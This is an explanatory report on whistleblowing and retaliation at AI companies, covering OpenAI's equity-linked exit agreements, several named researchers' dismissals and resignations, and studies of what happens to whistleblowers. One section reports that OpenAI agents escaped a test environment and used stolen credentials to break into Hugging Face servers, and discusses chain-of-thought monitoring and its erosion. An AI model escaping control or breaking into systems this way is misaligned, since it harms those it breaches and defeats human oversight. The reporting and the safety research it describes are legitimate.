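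Most departing employees signed, and some had much less than 60 days to decide. In two cases that Vox examined, the offer expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week, and a company representative replied that the seven-day limit applied. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

At least one former employee held out and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers. He would have kept the units but had no way to sell them.

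The agreement was also odd as a contract because OpenAI offered departing employees equity they already owned. Courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, such as severance pay. OpenAI could have argued that employees accepted the 60-day rule when they joined, but they had agreed only to a release, not a lifelong ban on criticism. Business Insider reported that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

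### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, and his job included forecasting AI progress. TIME reported that he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly if it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. By refusing to sign the exit papers, he kept his right to criticize the company, but he still could not disclose everything he knew because he was bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

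He guessed that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, though he found it hard to value. TIME's profile of him put it at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family had at most about $350,000 left. He assured people online that his family was doing fine.

Boisjoly and Wigand had specific facts to report, whereas Kokotajlo was giving up about $2 million to keep the option of criticizing OpenAI in the future. He wrote that he was not sure yet what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. He did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it. Most people in his position would probably sign, since it is hard to justify giving up so much money for a right you may never use. An agreement like OpenAI's is therefore especially good at silencing people who have doubts about their employer but haven't yet decided to speak.

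### The disclosure and the reversal

Piper's first story appeared on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said OpenAI had never "clawed back" anyone's vested equity and would drop the provision. He also said he had not known about it and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company.

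Altman may well have been right that OpenAI never took back anyone's equity, but the threat of doing so could still deter employees from speaking out.

Altman's claim that he hadn't known is harder to judge. The following Wednesday, Vox published leaked documents, including April 2023 incorporation papers for the company that held OpenAI's equity. These papers, which Altman had signed, let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero and decide who could sell in tender offers. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took his signature as a sign that he did know. Executives sign long legal documents without reading every clause, so the signature doesn't prove that he knew, but it does make him responsible for the policy. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.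 Yet Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day rule in plain language.

After the second story, OpenAI broadened its promises, saying it would never take away vested equity, even from people who had not signed. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing bans, except where the ban also bound OpenAI. A spokesperson said that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price in tender offers "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change, but did not explicitly promise that critics could sell.

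These promises covered Kokotajlo, so he presumably kept his units, though it is unclear whether he has sold any. He probably lost much less than he had expected, but he could not have known this when he refused to sign.

OpenAI still has considerable control over when former employees can sell their equity. In December 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock from current and former staff, with a limit of $10 million each. Fortune (2024) reported that current employees would come first if people offered more stock than SoftBank wanted. This disadvantaged all former employees, whether or not they had criticized the company. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (July 2026) described a former OpenAI researcher with about $700,000 in equity that he thought was overvalued. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reported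 that the company was abolishing the six months that new hires had to work before any of their equity vested. Someone who becomes worried in their first few months can now leave with some equity, even if they can't sell it yet.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, two weeks after the company had renounced its threats to departing employees' equity. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Five of the named signers, including Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI. Prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

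The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- They should set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
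- They should let current and former staff raise concerns in public too, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
- They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle was the most demanding, since it would excuse some people for breaking their confidentiality agreements. The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should try it first. Until then, they wanted people to be free to go straight to the public.

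Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on colleagues trusting one another to keep confidences. He called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". His concern was reasonable, because people will say less in a meeting if they think someone may publish their words. But his objection applies mainly to the fourth principle. A company can tolerate criticism, and stop using equity to prevent it, while still requiring employees to keep meetings confidential.

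Others thought the signers had little to reveal. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the newspaper article accompanying the letter was about Microsoft, which some employees believed had released a new version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges were thin. That is plausible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether someone is bound by a contract or has nothing more to say. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate was crucial.

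### The complaint to the securities regulator

Some whistleblowers also challenged the contracts under existing law. On 1 July 2024 their representatives wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, about a formal complaint they had recently filed. They asked the SEC to enforce its rules against nondisclosure agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The representatives identified their clients only as "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers.

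The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had required employees to waive their federal right to whistleblower compensation, which in finance can be a share of the resulting fine. Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs* adds that they wanted the SEC to fine the company for each improper agreement. Because the complaint was about contracts, they did not need to show that OpenAI's technology was dangerous or that any law regulated it. The complaint therefore avoided the gap in the law that the open letter had described, but it could only help people who wanted to talk to regulators, and offered little to an employee who wanted to criticize OpenAI in a newspaper.

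Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office released the letter, said OpenAI's policies appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers, meaning the policies could silence people the company had never punished. He raised this with Altman on 1 August (Grassley, 2024). It is unclear whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. He gave his account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel two months later, and most of the known details come from him.

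Aschenbrenner said he wrote an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop the Chinese Communist Party from stealing "key algorithmic secrets". After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with the board. Human resources then gave him a formal warning and, according to Futurism's summary of his account, called the memo "racist" and "unconstructive". A lawyer later questioned him about his views on AI progress and his team's loyalty to the company. He had also declined to sign a November 2023 staff letter demanding that the board resign after it fired Altman.

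Aschenbrenner told Patel, in remarks quoted by NDTV, that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which it considered confidential. He denied that the document contained anything sensitive and said sharing it was normal practice. He also said OpenAI had told him that raising security concerns with the board was a reason for his dismissal, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. OpenAI denied that those concerns had led to his departure.

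Aschenbrenner admits sharing the document, so the main question, as with Mitchell's files at Google, is whether the company would have dismissed someone else for it. The leak looks like a pretext if employees often sent such drafts to outsiders; otherwise, OpenAI had some reason to be strict, particularly with someone who had been telling it to guard its secrets better. The formal warning is the most worrying part of his account, because he received it for going to OpenAI's board, as the BART engineers had gone to theirs.

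Separate testimony supports Aschenbrenner's memo about weak security. William Saunders, who had also worked on Superalignment, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that OpenAI had left serious vulnerabilities open for long periods. He said that he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. His testimony does not show why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner.

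### Where they went

Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that OpenAI's safety culture had taken a "backseat" to new products. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month to continue his research. He found new work much more easily than Wigand had, probably because AI companies were competing for a small number of experienced researchers.

Ilya Sutskever, Leike's co-leader, had voted to fire Altman in 2023. He left OpenAI in the same month as Leike, but Nolan (2025) noted that he had not publicly criticized the company's approach to safety. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August. Far fewer people had criticized the company publicly under their own names.

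Kokotajlo has used the freedom to speak that he kept. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, and in April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might surpass human abilities. That month he also joined other former employees in opposing OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, through an open letter and a court brief that Fortune described. On 30 September 2026 he testified to a Senate subcommittee that the government should intervene to slow the race to automate AI research. In the published testimony (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he gave the wish to speak more freely as one of his two reasons for resigning, although two years before testifying he had not been sure what he would say.

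Saunders resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024 after three years there, according to Marcus, in *Scoop*, and signed the exit agreement to keep his right to sell his equity. OpenAI later told him that it did not intend to enforce the agreement's ban on criticism. Even so, he told TIME that he might lose access to "vested equity worth millions of dollars" by giving an interview. He later signed the open letter by name and testified to Congress. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) asked for legal protection for whistleblowers and a clear point of contact for them. Signing the agreement delayed his criticism by a few months but did not prevent it, though he might have stayed silent if Vox had not exposed the policy. There is little public record of his career since the hearing, and it is unclear whether he ever sold the equity.

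Aschenbrenner did best financially, at least for a while. Two months after his dismissal he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting very rapid progress in AI. It went viral, and he started a hedge fund of the same name that had grown to $1.5 billion by October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026 the fund nearly collapsed. It had borrowed to bet on AI companies, and when its lenders demanded more collateral, it had to sell much of its portfolio to Citadel, a larger investment firm. By August it was investing again, with a $400 million bet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*).

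Aschenbrenner's fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026), which implies that it had grown more than fivefold in the first half of the year. Those swings came from his trading, not from retaliation. In November he was considering a relaunch that would include trading with borrowed money again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

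## The OpenAI dismissals and the Anthropic resignation of autumn 2026

OpenAI stopped threatening departing employees' equity in 2024, but it could still dismiss people for what they shared with outsiders, as it had dismissed Aschenbrenner. On 1 October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called mishandling sensitive information. They criticized the company publicly only after losing their jobs. Three weeks before the dismissals, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic so that he could speak publicly, and told a very large audience that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

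### Working with outsiders

The researchers' jobs involved close contact with people outside OpenAI. In July 2026, a swarm of the company's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, the company that had hired Mitchell after she left Google. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), they did this to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

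OpenAI gave two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, six days inside the company. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics thought METR had too little time and access. METR published its findings in late August, and on 12 September Sam Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees.

Korbak and Balesni also worked on keeping models' reasoning readable. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other software can check it for signs that the model is planning to cheat, but this works only if the text is legible and reflects what the model is doing. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a position paper on the subject with researchers from across the industry, and its title called the method a "fragile opportunity". At OpenAI,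 Korbak investigated why the reasoning of the company's Astra models had become harder to monitor, and Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to prevent further losses. Wang co-led a program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

None of this conflicted with OpenAI's official position. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said publicly that the ability to monitor models' reasoning was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

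### The leak and the phones

On 1 September, the technology publication *The Information* published an article about a secret technique behind Astra that reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

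That month OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. It then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Employees can find it hard to refuse such a request when their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason.

The company reportedly suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt. He then worked at Redwood Research, one of the two organizations the company had let in after the Hugging Face break-in. The company found that at least some of the three had been using disappearing messages on Signal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, attributes these chats to all three, but Free Press Journal attributes them only to some.

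Disappearing messages are an ordinary privacy setting, and people who work on AI security have more reason than most to use it, but it can look like an attempt to hide something from an employer. Once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the researchers can show whether they contained secrets.

OpenAI had other reasons to worry about leaks at the time. Authorities had recently arrested a Saudi engineer at the company for allegedly bugging a room where its executives met. A company that fears spies may punish behavior it would have overlooked a few months earlier. The three researchers made a similar complaint, writing that conduct "considered normal last month" might now get people dismissed.

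Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building.

### The company's reasons and the researchers' answers

*The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said that day that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later they published a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied the next morning that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. It said the matter was a breach of trust and had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

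OpenAI also told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company did not publicly say what any of the three had disclosed, or to whom. Korbak, Wang and Balesni were more specific. Their letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answered for each of them separately, and they added details on social media.

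Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The investigation had no precedent, and he said OpenAI was still developing its rules while he worked on it. His account contradicts the company's claim that its policies were clear. OpenAI's explanation to *Fortune* did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. A changing explanation can be a sign of retaliation, but OpenAI's public statements are vague enough to also fit the specific reason Korbak says he heard.

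Balesni was discussing commitments with other companies, which he could hardly do without sharing some information. He said he had coordinated the work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before passing them on. The dispute in his case may therefore be about whether he removed enough, which outsiders can't judge without seeing the materials. Balesni said OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

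Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email and did not cite outside contact as the reason. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked, after she no longer needed it. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

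Wang's account should be the easiest of the three to check, since OpenAI would have her requests to IT and the executive would know whether she had reported the mistake. If her account is accurate and complete, dismissal was a very harsh response to an accident that the company's IT department had made possible. OpenAI may have had other evidence against her. The researchers mentioned rumors that someone had shared a board-level memo, but they said the company had never raised it with them.

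All three denied being the source for *The Information* and said the article had undermined their efforts to limit designs that nobody can monitor. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a leaker might have hoped that publicity would discourage such designs.

The letter does not mention Greenblatt, Signal or the phone checks, which the press reported about two weeks later. The researchers have since said they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

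### What remains unproved

Public evidence does not establish whether the three broke OpenAI's rules. *Bloomberg* reported that some of the information in question concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure, while other accounts refer to the design of its models. Both sides may have good reasons not to be more specific. More detail from OpenAI could expose the secrets it says it was protecting, and confidentiality agreements probably still bind the researchers.

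As with Aschenbrenner and Mitchell, it would also help to know whether the company tolerated similar conduct from other employees, such as discussing their work with outsiders on Signal. The researchers said they had followed the working norms of the time, but that is their own account. They may also have sincerely believed in openness and still disclosed more than the company allowed.

The dismissals are better evidence about the risks of outside contact than about the risks of public speech. OpenAI's reported search for the source of a leak resembles BART's 1972 search for the engineers who had gone to one of its directors. In both cases the employer acted before the people it dismissed had said anything publicly under their own names.

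NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three called OpenAI's stated grounds pretexts. Wang told the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". The letter also described former colleagues as afraid to speak, though the three are the only source for this, and such a chilling effect is hard to measure.

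The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to outside auditors, to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations. OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment. Clear rules would be useful whichever side is right about the dismissals. Employees would know what they could be dismissed for, and the company would face less suspicion of making up rules afterwards.

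### A gap in whistleblower law

The researchers probably have little protection under whistleblower law. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organization LawAI, said the law protects California whistleblowers when they disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not when they disclose it to private third parties or the press. Bullock said he had no firm opinion on the dismissals, because he didn't know what the three had shared. He added that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organizations.

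A good argument for that view is that an employee could otherwise hand trade secrets to almost anyone and call it safety work. But safety researchers often need outside experts to tell them whether a danger is real, and a government office may not have anyone who can. The distinction also produces odd results. In the week of the dismissals, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity risks from its models. The law would probably have protected an employee who gave that office evidence of a violation, but not one who gave the same evidence to Redwood Research.

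Nolan points out that OpenAI was distinguishing approved from unapproved sharing just as AI companies were starting to give outside evaluators access. Korbak's position was particularly awkward because OpenAI had approved the relationship with METR but, by his account, punished him for how he conducted it.

It is unclear whether any of the three has sued or where they now work. All three had strong credentials. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI. Other AI companies may hesitate to hire people whom OpenAI has publicly accused of mishandling secrets. Nonprofits and government institutes might worry less, especially if they agree with the researchers about openness.

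### The response from Congress

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and dozens of other members of Congress had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August to explain recent security failures. Both companies replied, but neither gave Casar as much information as he wanted, according to his *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). When he heard about the dismissals, he wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers".

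On 29 October Casar led 20 House Democrats in a letter to Altman with 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including people who talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. They asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The company had paused work on its most capable models, and they wanted the pause to last until independent oversight was in place.

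The lawmakers also said, citing *The New York Times*, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives had answered that testing needed to be quick if the company was to meet its release dates. OpenAI's reply to Casar on 31 August had not mentioned this.

On the day of the new letter, OpenAI said it had replayed the break-in with its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The test suggests that the two employees were right and that better monitoring might have helped. Their experience also helps explain why a safety researcher might value outside contacts, but it is not evidence of whether the three dismissed researchers broke any rules.

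The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November, and it is unclear whether OpenAI gave any. The letter had little force because Democrats were in the minority in the House and could not issue subpoenas on their own. It also contained no threat like the one to Thiokol's NASA contracts in 1986.

### A petition with 394 signatures

Many more OpenAI employees have taken part in collective dissent. Korbak and colleagues wrote that 394 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition about how fast companies should develop the most advanced AI. The petition popularized Wang's term "pacing". In 2024, only four people then working at OpenAI signed the "Right to Warn" letter, all anonymously.

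The difference may have several causes. Employees may have become more worried about the technology or less afraid of losing equity, and a petition about the pace of the whole industry is easier to sign than one that accuses your own employer. Signing as a group also gave them some protection, as it had for Gebru's supporters at Google.

The letter did not link the petition to Wang's dismissal. It is unclear whether any signers have suffered for signing. A bad review or a missed promotion would rarely become public, so a lack of news would not prove that OpenAI had retaliated against none of them.

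### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He said he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he had been at Anthropic for only the last four months. One headline on the AP's story wrongly placed all three years at Anthropic.

He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that is much more capable than people and can improve itself. He said they cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. He warned that the systems they were building would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He also wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before the decade ends.

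Coxon's claims were mostly predictions and judgments. As far as the press coverage shows, he did not reveal a secret document or an unknown accident. His most checkable claim was about what his colleagues believed, and some of them confirmed it within days. A confidentiality agreement would therefore have been less of an obstacle for him than it was for Wigand. A non-disparagement agreement could have caused him more trouble, but it is unclear whether he had signed one with either company.

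His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). X counts views, so the number of people may have been lower. Very few dissenters have attracted so much attention so quickly. The BART engineers spent years writing memos that hardly anyone read, and Wigand waited almost six months for CBS to broadcast his interview.

Dozens of members of Congress soon called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Casar would introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while another senator proposed a special committee on AI. House Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the warning as urgent. The senior Democrat on one committee told Axios, "I think he's wrong", and said people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*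 (Solender, 2026) reports these reactions.

Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". Some skeptics suspect that talk of catastrophe is meant to make AI products seem all-powerful, but this accusation is less plausible against Coxon than against a company, because he had quit and no longer stood to gain from his employer's sales.

Coxon gave up his equity when he left, but its value has not been disclosed. Companies often require new employees to stay for a year before any equity vests, so after four months he may have lost only what anyone leaving that early would lose. Kokotajlo, by contrast, believed he was giving up equity he had already earned. Coxon's sacrifice could still have been large, since AI companies pay so much in equity and Anthropic was preparing to go public.

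Coxon was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing on AI on 5 October and confirmed that he planned to attend. Council Speaker Julie Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to appear. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) also lists Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, among those expected. The critics' former employers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were sending representatives, as was Meta. Those three companies had agreed to come only after Menin's office warned that it might subpoena them.

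One proposal before the council would give whistleblowers a share of any fines AI companies pay for violations the whistleblowers report. It probably would not help someone in Coxon's position, because his main complaint was that the companies were taking enormous risks, whether or not this was illegal. It is unclear what work he has done since the hearing.

### The colleagues who agreed with him

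Several current Anthropic employees publicly supported Coxon's warning. Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years.

It is unclear whether Anthropic treated Hubinger or Marks differently afterwards. Their remarks were also less confrontational than Coxon's. They agreed with him that AI could kill everyone, which Anthropic does not deny. The company warned of "existential risks to humanity" in its share-offering filing, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Coxon also accused Anthropic of putting competition ahead of safety, even though it had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Hubinger and Marks did not repeat that accusation in their quoted remarks, so their experience would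 not show how Anthropic treats an employee who publicly accuses it of recklessness.

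## How often dissenters are punished, according to systematic studies

Boisjoly, Wigand and Gebru are well known partly because of what happened to them, so their cases can't show how often employers punish dissent. To estimate that, researchers would have to select people who spoke up without regard to what happened to them afterwards. Most studies of whistleblowers instead find their subjects through public lists, lawsuits or advocacy groups, and report that retaliation is the usual outcome. Surveys of ordinary employees have sometimes found much less retaliation. In 2011, 22% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered it. The two kinds of study disagree partly because people who were punished are easier to find, and partly because the researchers counted different things.

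### The Glazers' interviews

The sociologist Myron Glazer and the historian Penina Glazer studied what became of whistleblowers over many years. By late 1986 they had talked to about 55, according to the *New York Times* article *The Whistle Blowers' Morning After* (Kleinfield, 1986). Their book, *Whistleblowers* (Glazer, 1991), covers 64 ethical resisters and their spouses. Kirkus Reviews described the resisters as mostly conservative people, devoted to their work and organizations. A few were famous, such as Frank Serpico, who fought corruption in the New York police.

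Myron Glazer told Kleinfield that most of the people he and Penina Glazer interviewed eventually rebuilt their careers and emotional lives, but usually had to move into other kinds of work, which normally paid less. Kleinfield wrote, more bleakly, that whistleblowers, with few exceptions, lose their professions as well as their jobs. Both can be true, because someone can rebuild a career without returning to the old one, as Boisjoly and Wigand did. A study based on a single interview with each person, a year after their dismissal, would have found many of them at their worst and missed their recovery.

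Kleinfield also profiled three whistleblowers whose recoveries were very different. Charles Atchison earned more than $1,000 a week inspecting work at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas for the construction company Brown & Root. Around 1982 he told regulators about safety violations there and lost his job. The company said he performed dismally. He found a similar job in New Orleans but was dismissed after a week, when he had to leave to testify about Comanche Peak. A power plant in Illinois then withdrew an offer two days before he was due to set off. By his account, both employers called him a troublemaker.

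Atchison drove a tow truck for a while and collected beer cans from the roadside to sell as scrap. He lost his house in 1983. By 1986 he was inspecting again, for an aerospace company, at about $10 an hour. The utility that owned Comanche Peak eventually admitted some of his charges were correct but said many were not.

Kermit Vandivier had a much easier time. He was a technical writer at a B.F. Goodrich factory in Troy, Ohio, and by his own account helped write a false report approving a defective aircraft brake. In October 1968 he resigned and took the matter to the FBI and later to Congress. Goodrich said his allegations did not hold up. He already wrote a column for the local newspaper, which had promised him a full-time job, and he started there on the same $135 a week. He was still there 18 years later. Nobody at the factory had lost a job over it, which he thought was why his neighbors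 had not turned against him.

The third, James Pope, was a division chief at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In late 1978 he complained to Congress that the agency was neglecting a device that could prevent mid-air collisions. The FAA transferred him to Seattle, where he learned that his new post did not exist. He spent his days reading, and answering phones while the secretaries were on break. After he took his story to a newspaper, the agency quickly made him an airport inspector. In 1981 it fired him for insubordination while he was on sick leave, then reversed the firing and retired him on disability at full pay. An FAA spokesman said Pope was "dead wrong" about the device. In 1985 NASA hired him to help test a satellite, under a boss who knew about his past and didn't mind.

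Vandivier had arranged his next job before he resigned, in an industry where Goodrich's opinion of him didn't matter. Pope found a manager willing to overlook his reputation. Atchison kept applying to nuclear plants, where his reputation hurt him most, and recovered only after he left the industry. Three people chosen by a journalist can't establish what helps in general, but Glazer also said that most of his interviewees had to leave their industry. Leaving is harder for specialists. Inspection skills transfer fairly well from reactors to aircraft, but a scientist who has spent 20 years on one kind of reactor may have nowhere comparable to go.

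### Losses among known whistleblowers

The Glazers' interviews are better for describing what happened to people than for counting how often it happened. Beri and Baker (2026) made a more recent attempt to count in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020. At least half of the people had a postgraduate degree, and a fifth of the cases were about safety violations, so the sample somewhat resembles the scientists and engineers discussed here. Beri typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields.

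News reports often leave out whether something happened, so the results are ranges. Unclear cases count as "no" in the lower figure and "yes" in the higher one.

| Outcome | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

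Even in this group of famous cases, fewer than a third of the whistleblowers suffered an unjust dismissal, so it was less common than stories like those of the BART engineers can suggest. The share whose careers benefited is also higher than one might expect, but some of the benefits were not ones an engineer could hope for. Erin Brockovich, who is counted in that share, received $2.5 million from the settlement of her case and was not an employee of the company she exposed.

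Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only well-known cases in which the disclosure succeeded. Neither list would include a person who reported a danger, was ignored and quietly lost a job, or a person whose manager thanked them and fixed the problem. The sample is also so small that, even if the lists were representative, chance alone could easily move a result of 60% up or down by about 18 percentage points.

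The 2018 survey by Kenny and colleagues gives more detail about money, though it can't show how common retaliation is because it left out people who had kept their jobs undisturbed. Of the 92 respondents, 63% said their employer had dismissed them, 28% had resigned, and 62% had been demoted or moved to more menial work. These add up to more than 100% because an employer can demote someone and later dismiss them.

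The survey can show how people fare after losing their position. Sixty of them gave their income before and after. Forty earned less afterwards, nine about the same and eleven more. The survey also gives an average drop in earnings of 67%, but this can't be right for all sixty. Twenty of them had lost nothing, so the other forty would have had to lose more than their entire income to produce that average. The figure may describe only the people whose income fell, or it may have been confused with the share of people whose income fell, which was also 67%.

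Those who spent time out of work were unemployed for three and a half years on average. Kenny and colleagues put the average total cost, including lost income and legal, medical and other expenses, at £216,987 per person. For those who reported lost earnings, it was £483,654. The costs were very uneven, with 39 people losing more than £100,000 and four losing more than £1 million, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular person should expect.

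The figures on blacklisting are harder to believe. Of the 77 people who answered the question, 64% said they had written proof that their industry had blacklisted them, 21% said they had verbal proof, and 29% said they had not been blacklisted. These figures also add up to more than 100%, so some people must have given two answers. Employers have good reason not to put a blacklist in writing, so it is surprising that written proof was three times as common as verbal proof. About seven in ten reported being blacklisted, and that figure is safer to use than the split between written and verbal proof.

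Kenny and colleagues argue that their survey may understate the harm from speaking up, since people in touch with advocacy groups may cope better than those without that support. This is reasonable for whistleblowers who lost their jobs, but it doesn't show that the survey understates the harm to whistleblowers in general, most of whom may have kept their jobs.

### Effects on health

About two-thirds of the people in the same survey said their mental health had worsened, and about as many said their physical health had. All of them thought the changes were related to their disclosure. In the separate interviews, only one of 58 whistleblowers could say with certainty that speaking up had not affected their health, and some had attempted suicide.

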